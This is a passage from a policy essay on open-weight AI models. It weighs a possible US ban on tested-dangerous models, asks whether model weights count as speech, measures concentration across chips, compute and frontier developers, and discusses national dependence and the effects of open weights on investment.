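The argument for a ban is weakest on whether it would keep a model from attackers. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people would still need a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and that US law can reach both. He compares the ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals disobey them.

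The comparison with guns works for careless or impulsive users, who may give up if a model is hard to find. It fails for a determined group, because a single copy of the weights, unlike a gun, can be duplicated a million times. MacCarthy accepts that the US could not easily reach foreign hosts and users. A ban would therefore work best before publication, but the US government can impose one at that stage only on American developers. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that shutting down American open-weight models would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models.

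The Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model, and it may eventually want to. In July, Lawfare published a prediction that the period of highly capable open-weight releases was ending, because the government would not tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long.

**The loss to lawful users** depends on how narrow the ban is. A ban on all Chinese models would take tools from start-ups and from defenders such as Hugging Face, while banning one model that had failed a test would harm lawful users much less, since they could switch to another. Banning only models that fail would also give developers a reason to filter training data or take other precautions before the test.

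The argument therefore supports, at most, a ban on distributing specific models that tests have found to have dangerous capabilities. Such a ban could not make a published model unavailable, but it would delay some misusers and would be more effective if several countries adopted it.

### Are weights speech?

An American ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring permission first could be a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (October 2026) called it unclear whether weights are speech.

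Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights are mostly not speech protected by the First Amendment. Programmers read source code and use it to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. For example, nobody can learn what Moonshot's engineers think by reading the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up Kimi K3.

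An essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and they model human expression. To restrict them, the government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) adds a right to information, which matters for Chinese models. An American who wants to download Kimi K3 could claim a right to receive it even if Moonshot has no constitutional right to publish it.

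Rozenshtein's argument is more persuasive for the weights themselves, since people value them for what they do when a computer runs them. But a court could accept his argument and still find a problem with a ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. First Amendment protection would not rule out all regulation, either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some First Amendment dimension but still leaves room for safety laws.

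The form of the ban therefore matters as much as the legal status of weights. A rule against a model that has failed a specific test is easier to defend than a ban on a whole category, because the government can identify the danger and show that it has restricted no more than necessary. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts decide about weights. In American law, these protections typically include a short deadline for the official decision, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the government. The June order would be a poor template, since the Commerce Department sent it privately, gave Anthropic its evidence only orally and put it into effect before any court had seen it.

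## How few hold the chips, the compute and the frontier models

The order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 offline everywhere, which was possible because one company controlled access to it. Concentration is the degree to which few parties hold a resource or capability. It is high along most of the AI supply chain, from the makers of chip-printing machines to the developers of the strongest models, both closed and open-weight.

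### Three meanings of concentration

The claim that a few companies dominate AI can refer to different things:

- **Share of a market:** how much of the sales, downloads or use goes to each company. TSMC, for example, takes 72.5% of the world's revenue from contract chip manufacture.
- **Share of a physical resource:** how much of the existing stock each party holds. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute.
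- **Possession of a capability that others lack:** what one developer's models can do and other developers' cannot, such as completing the hardest of UK AISI's hacking tests.

Anthropic builds some of the most capable models but owns very little of the hardware they run on.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

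HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three companies hold 80%, 10% and 10% of a market, the index is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal companies score about 3,333. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Because the HHI squares each share, large shares count for far more than small ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses it alongside the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among all participants and runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1. A market split equally between two companies has a Gini coefficient of 0 but an HHI of 5,000. If a thousand hobbyists then each published a model that hardly anyone downloaded, the Gini coefficient would rise close to 1 and the HHI would barely change.

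The HHI leaves out several things that matter for AI:

- **Where the market ends.** TSMC's 72.5% is a share of contract manufacture, in which factories make chips that other companies designed. The market researcher IDC (2026) uses a wider definition that includes companies making their own designs, and expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026. TSMC alone adds 5,256 points to the index under the narrow definition and 1,936 under the wide one.
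- **Ties between markets.** In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. The purchase would put the leading designer of AI chips and the main hub for open-weight models under one owner without changing the HHI of either market.
- **Turnover.** A company with a large share this year may have none the next, as Meta's open-weight models show below.
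- **Capability.** If only one developer can do something, there may be no market yet and so no shares to square.

### From lithography machines to data centres

The published shares give these approximate scores:

| Layer | Largest holders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Contract chip manufacture, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | About 5,350 |
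| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About 3,900 |
| All DRAM memory, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | About 2,700 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | At least 1,000 |

**Lithography.** These machines print circuits onto silicon. Every manufacturer of advanced chips, including TSMC's competitors, depends on ASML for them.

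TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's quarterly revenue at nearly $40.2 billion, about 12 times Samsung's. These figures include chips for televisions and laptops, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher than its overall share of 72.5%. Revenue at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC grew by 20% in one quarter, but the growth came mainly from consumer electronics and the supporting chips in AI servers.

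**Memory.** AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. This layer is becoming slightly less concentrated. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix's share fell from 58% to 50% in a quarter while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell by only about 300 points because the same three companies still supply everyone. They also account for 87% of sales of DRAM, the wider category of working memory, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean news site iNews24.

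**Chip design.** Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that the products cost about a quarter of their sale price to make. This suggests that buyers have few good alternatives. Google and Amazon also have their own AI chips made, largely for their own data centres, so Nvidia's revenue does not show its market share. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

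**Ownership of compute.** The five largest American owners held 71% of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total amount of compute has also grown enormously. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, would be about 1,000 if the five held equal shares, and higher if their shares were unequal. Ownership is therefore probably less concentrated than manufacture.

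Hedlin cites an estimate that the US hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. The 71% figure measures ownership rather than location, and American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so it probably understates China's share.

### How many developers are at the frontier

Owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip:

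| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total above 15 million, so the five used around two-fifths of it. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers and to uses such as advertising and content recommendation.

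OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. The company has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is roughly three times what it spent in 2025 and far more than the cost of training one model. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and R&D. If that split holds, about $25 billion will go to R&D in 2026. In 2024, most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

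The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. Five companies qualify by compute, but only OpenAI's models had succeeded on UK AISI's hardest simulated network by December. A Stanford University tally cited by Hedlin covers a broader group of "significant" models, listing 59 from the US in 2025, 35 from China and one each from France and the UK. Many of these were well below the frontier, and one company can produce several.

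### Who publishes the capable open-weight models

Thousands of people and organisations publish model weights, but few publish anything close to the frontier. Hedlin's examples of the most capable open-weight models in September 2026 came from four Chinese companies: Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon joined them in December with Ergo.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face and found that the best Chinese ones overtook the best American ones in late 2024. In their May 2026 list of the most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters, the top ten came from just five developers: five models from DeepSeek, two from Meta and one each from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba.

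Small models have more publishers because they cost less to train. Even there, Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The leading American developers are not absent, though. Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size using a measure they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = the model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

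Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. A country's total can therefore hide large differences between its models.

### How downloads divide

By March 2026, the models in Lambert and Brand's survey had 2.04 billion downloads, including automated ones. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American models, which had led a year earlier, for 723 million, and European models for 163 million. Qwen had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama 476 million, and these two families alone contribute nearly 2,700 points to the HHI.

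Rai (2026) reports for Bloomberg that Alibaba's open-weight models passed 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026. That is more than three times Qwen's cumulative total in March, but the two figures may have been counted differently, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth.

Estimates of the Chinese share vary widely for the same reason:

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
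|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of new model, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight use in 2026 research papers that use one model family | 60.5% |
| ifeng Technology | Open-weight tokens on the OpenRouter platform | 83% |

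Longpre and colleagues include image and speech models and count at most one download per user per day. They also credit volunteers and small groups with downloads of the models they repackage from other developers, often at lower numerical precision. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. This method measures who distributes models, while Lambert and Brand's comes closer to measuring who trains them. The 41% figure comes from Hugging Face (2026).

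*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures which models researchers use instead of counting downloads. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the papers that used one model family and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%, so the growth of open-weight models in research came mostly from Chinese ones.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. Automated software tests repeatedly fetch small models, which inflates their download counts. A hosting company can download a large model once and serve millions of customers. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, about a thirtieth of Gemma 4 12B's size. Download counts therefore mainly measure the popularity of small models, which are the least relevant to concentration at the frontier.

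### How paid use divides

OpenRouter gives customers access to many companies' models through one API. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These figures imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models.

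Open-weight use is concentrated. ifeng Technology (2026) reports from the same study that seven of the platform's ten leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), the five most used models of any kind in one October week came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens.

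These positions change quickly. Llama's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover the ten most used models each month. DeepSeek's share fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% in January 2026, while Xiaomi's rose from zero to 27% in about a month. Customers can switch models by changing a line of code, but a chip designer that wants to leave TSMC needs another factory able to make its chips.

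OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and Longpre and colleagues warn that its figures are skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere. The figures also omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so closed models probably have a larger share of total use than they suggest.

### What produces the concentration

A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, and the cost is the same however many it later wins. If training costs $500 million, that is $500 per customer with a million customers and $5 with a hundred million. A newcomer with few customers must charge more or find investors willing to bear the loss. Publishing the weights makes the cost harder to recover, because other companies can sell access to the model without paying for its training. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money for this reason.

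**Scarce chips.** When factories cannot meet demand, buyers who can sign large contracts years ahead get the chips first. TSMC's production lines for the main AI chips were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Hsiao (2026) reports in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes that SK hynix sells much of its memory through long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Nvidia's own commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, and the largest data-centre companies accounted for 56% of its data-centre sales.

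**Revenue from the last model pays for the next.** A developer with a better model can charge more, rent more compute and train a better successor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* attributes the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to revenue and funding. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI thinks they may use a much larger share of that supply within a few years.

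Few companies publish open-weight models near the frontier because of the same costs and shortages. Distillation can reduce the cost of training but does not remove it.

### What pulls the other way

Competition is growing in some hardware layers. Google's and Amazon's chips give large customers an alternative to Nvidia. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung began selling products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, in early 2026, before TSMC's customers did. But an early launch does not guarantee high-volume production, and Samsung's share of contract chip manufacturing still fell in the second quarter.

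Companies can also rent compute instead of owning it. Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Running models is an easier business to enter than training them. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year.

Cheaper models put pressure on the leading developers' revenue. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) argues that if businesses can get most of what they need from models they control, closed developers may struggle to justify their prices and investments. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between January and late November. ifeng Technology reports that customers switching to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28% of the fall.

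So far, the pressure has at most slowed the closed developers' growth. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold over the same period, and customers spent about six times as much on closed models in November as they had on all models in January. The price cuts may matter more in future, since OpenRouter says weekly spending has not kept up with use since early October.

### Why the easiest layers to control are the most concentrated

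Sastry and colleagues say chips are governable partly because they have few suppliers. A government has to deal with one company to restrict advanced lithography machines and three to restrict high-bandwidth memory, but it would have to reach everyone with a suitable laptop to stop people from running small open-weight models.

Control and concentration both arise when a factory or machine costs billions and takes years to copy. This keeps competitors out, so a customer whom the supplier refuses can't buy elsewhere.

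So some attempts to reduce concentration would also weaken control. If Intel and Samsung took half of TSMC's AI chip business, buyers would be less dependent on one supplier, but export controls would have to cover more factories. A policy that relies on a few suppliers also gives governments a reason to protect those suppliers' positions, and it gives the suppliers influence over the rules. MacCarthy thinks Nvidia had such influence on the US review of new models.

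Concentration makes control easier only for a government that has authority over the companies. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean, so the US government needs other governments' cooperation to control these parts of the supply chain. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from a handful of Chinese companies, so the Chinese government has similar power over these models until the companies release the weights.

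## Whether publishing weights spreads power

Supporters of open-weight models often present them as a remedy for concentration. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Published weights let other people run a capable model.
2. Those people can adapt the model without asking permission.
3. Competition lowers prices.
4. No single supplier or government can cut users off.
5. Capability and power are therefore more widely held.

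The conclusion combines capability and power, but people can have one without the other. Capability is what people can do with the models they have. Power, in this argument, is the ability to decide who gets AI, on what terms, and what developers build next.

### Running and adapting a published model

Many people run published models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Large American companies have been slower to adopt open-weight models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' API use in finished products. That figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, and the article's author works for Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models.

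People also adapt these models in ways their developers never planned. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT. These projects can start from a published model instead of paying for a full training run.

Some businesses still need permission to use open-weight models. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to get Moonshot's agreement once their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026). A university running its own copy is unaffected. But few users can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so Moonshot keeps some control over the large hosts that many of them rely on.

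### What happens to prices

Estimates of how much open-weight models save vary widely. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, writes that hosted open-weight models generally cost less than 10% as much per token as frontier models. The investor Tunguz found the median open-weight frontier model only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. Much of the difference probably comes from which models they compared, since the largest open-weight models cost far more to run than small ones.

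A price per token can also mislead. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, gives these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, closed) | $5 | $30 |

Suppose a task has 10,000 input tokens and Sol uses 2,000 output tokens. The task would cost 11 cents on Sol. On Kimi K3 it would cost 6 cents with the same number of output tokens, but 12 cents with three times as many. Thompson reports that Kimi uses enough extra tokens to cancel its price advantage.

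Having several sellers does not guarantee a lower price. On 27 July, seven hosts were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, and most charged the same $3 for input. They all need the same scarce chips. Thompson thinks this scarcity also explains the high prices of closed models, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot meet demand and so can charge more. If so, some of the price gap between closed and open-weight models will close as companies build more data centres, whatever happens to open-weight models.

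Competition has nevertheless made a given level of capability cheaper, as the fall in OpenRouter's average price shows. People who can use a model some months behind the frontier benefit most, while those who need the best model still have few sellers to choose from.

### Who can still cut users off

Nobody can cut users off from a model they have already downloaded. But a provider could still cut off access to the machines they rent, and a developer could withhold its next model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries using Chinese models come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they hold.

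Publishers can stop releasing weights, as Alibaba did with its leading models earlier in 2026 before resuming. Consensus Drift warns that many national projects would need a new starting point if Meta kept its future frontier models closed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that government support has contributed substantially to the success of open-weight models in China and may not last.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a meeting at which China's commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to curb foreign access to the most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

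On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft covers the highest-ranked models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft exempts access through websites and APIs, and technology that is already public. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

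In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The exemptions limit this shift. If officials refused a licence for a new model, foreigners could still keep their old copies and buy hosted access to the new model, but they could not run it themselves. They would then depend on a Chinese host much as Claude's users depend on Anthropic.

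How much harm this would do depends on how the model is used. A hospital could summarise patient records with the same model for years, whereas a security team facing attackers with newer models would soon need a replacement.

### Why capability can spread without power

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against the view that publishing weights spreads power, in *Nature* in 2024. They accepted that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argued that it does not by itself change the concentration of power, because a few companies still control the computing power, data, labour and development tools needed to build and deploy AI at scale.

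Events since then mostly support them. People who download Kimi K3 usually run it on chips from the same few suppliers, and customers still spend most of their money on closed models. Fine-tuning can make a published model better at particular tasks, but building its successor takes a training cluster. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he contrasts today's users of open-weight models with a world in which each could be a frontier developer.

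Publishing weights can also strengthen the publisher. Sharma describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to bring customers to its cloud business and cites reports that Moonshot's API revenue tripled after it released Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* adds that publication lets Kimi K3 spread far beyond Moonshot's own computers.

Thompson sees the same logic in Chinese policy. When one product becomes cheap, people buy more of the products used with it. Cheap AI models should therefore increase demand for robots and other manufactured goods, where China is strong.

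Users can keep a published model and benefit from it even if the publisher's motive was selfish. The motive helps predict when the publisher will stop releasing models. A company that gives models away to win customers may stop once it has enough.

Kristian Stout, writing for Truth on the Market, offers Linux as an encouraging precedent. The free operating system became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry. But Linux also supports Widder and colleagues' argument. Free software gave millions of people a capable tool but little say over the industry built on it, and a few very large companies earn much of the money in cloud computing.

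### A country choosing between two dependencies

National independence is the hardest test of the argument that publishing weights spreads power. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes governments' growing dependence on a few companies and jurisdictions. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration to pursue "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

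Few countries can achieve that. Consider a middle-income country whose health ministry wants AI to help its clinics. It could buy hosted access to an American model, or run a large Chinese open-weight model on chips rented from a foreign cloud company:

| What the country could lose | With a hosted American model | With a Chinese open-weight model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| The model it uses now | The developer or the US government can end access at once | Nobody can recall the weights, but the cloud company or a government with authority over it can stop the machines |
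| Better models later | The same parties can withhold them | The Chinese developer or government can withhold them |
| Confidential data | The developer and any cloud company involved may be able to read it | The cloud company may be able to read it; the Chinese developer ordinarily receives nothing |
| Control over changes | The developer can alter or retire the model | The ministry decides when to change it, but must find and fix faults itself |
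| Performance | Little, while access lasts | Several months of progress |

The US order of June 2026 was an example of the danger in the top row of the hosted column. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models afterwards, at least "on the margin". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, had earlier predicted in an interview with Interconnects that government pressure on a closed developer would help open-weight AI in the long run.

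If the ministry loses its cloud service, it can move its copy of the Chinese model to another provider, while a customer cut off from Claude has no copy to move. An Indian opinion article, *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), concludes that a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware might leave India more independent than an American API would. That conclusion depends heavily on where the hardware is. Sharma reports that African national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds, so a country could run a Chinese model and still lose it because of a US government decision.

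In 2025, Malaysia's government announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

Dependence on China could deepen slowly. Sharma compares Chinese models to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia had to divide the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Replacing Chinese equipment is also expensive. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural American networks, but the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion.

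The comparison has limits, because software is easier to replace than radio masts. Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model within months is still free to choose another supplier. That freedom could shrink if its engineers, tools and fine-tuned models all came to depend on one Chinese model family. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly warns Europe that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependency with another.

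Buying local hardware would remove the need to rent computing from a foreign company, but CNAS points out that keeping everything in one country can make a system more fragile. When Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in one region of the United Arab Emirates, rules requiring data to stay in the country limited the use of backups abroad.

For the health ministry, a mixture is probably safest. It could buy hosted access for difficult work and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, with copies at more than one site. A small model on its own servers would protect basic services from decisions made in Washington or Beijing, although it would be less capable. Southeast Asia's main regional models are similarly built on both American and Chinese models.

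### Do open weights discourage investment?

Ball objects that open-weight models slow progress at the frontier. In a post of 17 July, reproduced in full by onusoz (2026), Ball called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they deter spending on AI infrastructure. In a later clarification reported by cloudmagazin (2026), Ball said that open-weight models spread existing AI about as fast as closed ones do, but weaken the incentive to pay for the next advance.

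The reasoning depends on how developers recover their costs. In a June essay quoted by Willison, Ball explained that a developer has only a few months after release to earn back what it spent before competitors catch up and profits per sale fall.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open-weight model matches it. If the profit then disappears, the developer makes $600 million overall with an eight-month lead but loses $200 million with a four-month lead. Investors who expect the shorter lead may not pay for the training.

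Thompson disputes the assumption that the profit disappears. Open weights save a competitor the cost of research, but each answer still costs money to produce. If three suppliers can produce the same thing for $10, $15 and $20, and buyers need all three, the price settles near $20 and the cheapest supplier earns about $10 a unit. Thompson expects the frontier developers to have the lowest costs, because they have had months to make their models efficient. If the developer in the example still earned $100 million a month after being matched, a four-month lead would leave it $200 million ahead after eight months.

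Stout adds that customers who leave the best models for cheaper ones have decided that the difference in quality is not worth paying for. This is a reply to a complaint about unfair competition, but it doesn't resolve Ball's concern about progress, because customers may make a sensible choice today that leaves too little money for research they would have valued later.

Spending has not fallen so far. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined forecasts for the year changed as follows:

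| Date of forecast | Planned spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | At least $640 billion |
| July | $720–745 billion |
| October | $720–740 billion |

The small reduction in October came from Microsoft, which attributed it to other companies delivering capacity late. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) also found strong demand for AI in the October results.

These figures are evidence against a large, immediate effect, but they don't rule out a smaller or later one. Companies order data centres years ahead and can also use them to serve open-weight models. Nobody knows what they would have spent without Kimi K3. Ball's effect is possible in economic theory. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* cites an economic model by Xu and colleagues in which openness passes knowledge to rivals and can reduce investment and overall welfare. The paper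 also says that a developer that releases its weights can benefit, because wider use can help improve its next model, and that there is little empirical research on the trade-off.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, accepts Ball's prediction but welcomes the result. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, he expects lower profits and valuations to slow frontier developers somewhat, though OpenAI and Anthropic would still be among the most valuable companies. He thinks more businesses could then adapt AI to their own needs, power would be less concentrated, and society would have more time to deal with new capabilities.

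Ball also warned that a world dominated by open-weight models might end in "full AI communism", where the state provides AI as public infrastructure because no business can profit from it. Stout replies that private companies and volunteers already supply free software without the state taking over. State provision is therefore not inevitable, but training a frontier model costs far more than developing most free software, so the comparison does not settle who would pay.

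Both sides have money at stake. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-weight models probably undermine the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls the debate opportunistic. Ball's employer nevertheless signed the July letter supporting open weights, and Ball wrote a post dismissing the idea of banning them.

### Power in few hands or dangerous ability in many

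Alexander describes the hope behind open weights in terms of "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". A yeoman owned the land he farmed, and a person who has downloaded a model can likewise keep using it without a company's permission. Lambert worries that any single company would probably have trouble controlling such an important technology safely.

The opposing fear is that if nobody can cut off a hospital, nobody can cut off an attacker who has the same model. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* acknowledges "real and distinct risks" once weights leave the developer's control. On the other side, Dario Amodei's statement for Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about capable and potentially dangerous models.

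Some of their disagreements are about facts, which better evidence could settle:

- whether open-weight releases reduce investment at the frontier, and by how much;
- whether a particular model helps attackers more than defenders;
- whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models;
- whether governments would act on an early, limited disaster before a much larger one.

Alexander expects governments to act in time, so would wait for evidence of harm instead of campaigning for a ban now. But Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

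Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. People differ on how much risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for independence from a few companies, and on whether they worry more about strangers or about governments and those companies. They also differ on who may take such a risk on others' behalf, since an attack could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision to publish.

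The dispute over investment is about both facts and values. Ball and Thompson disagree about whether open weights will take away the profits that pay for frontier research. Ball and Lambert largely agree on that question but disagree about whether slower progress is bad. More data on spending could settle only the first disagreement.

A person can hold both fears. Lambert supports open-weight models but thinks that publishing one far ahead of all others would be seriously risky. He wants the best models to stay closed for several months before open-weight ones match them. This compromise gives users a capable model they can keep and defenders some warning, but it works only if the lag lasts and defenders use the time.
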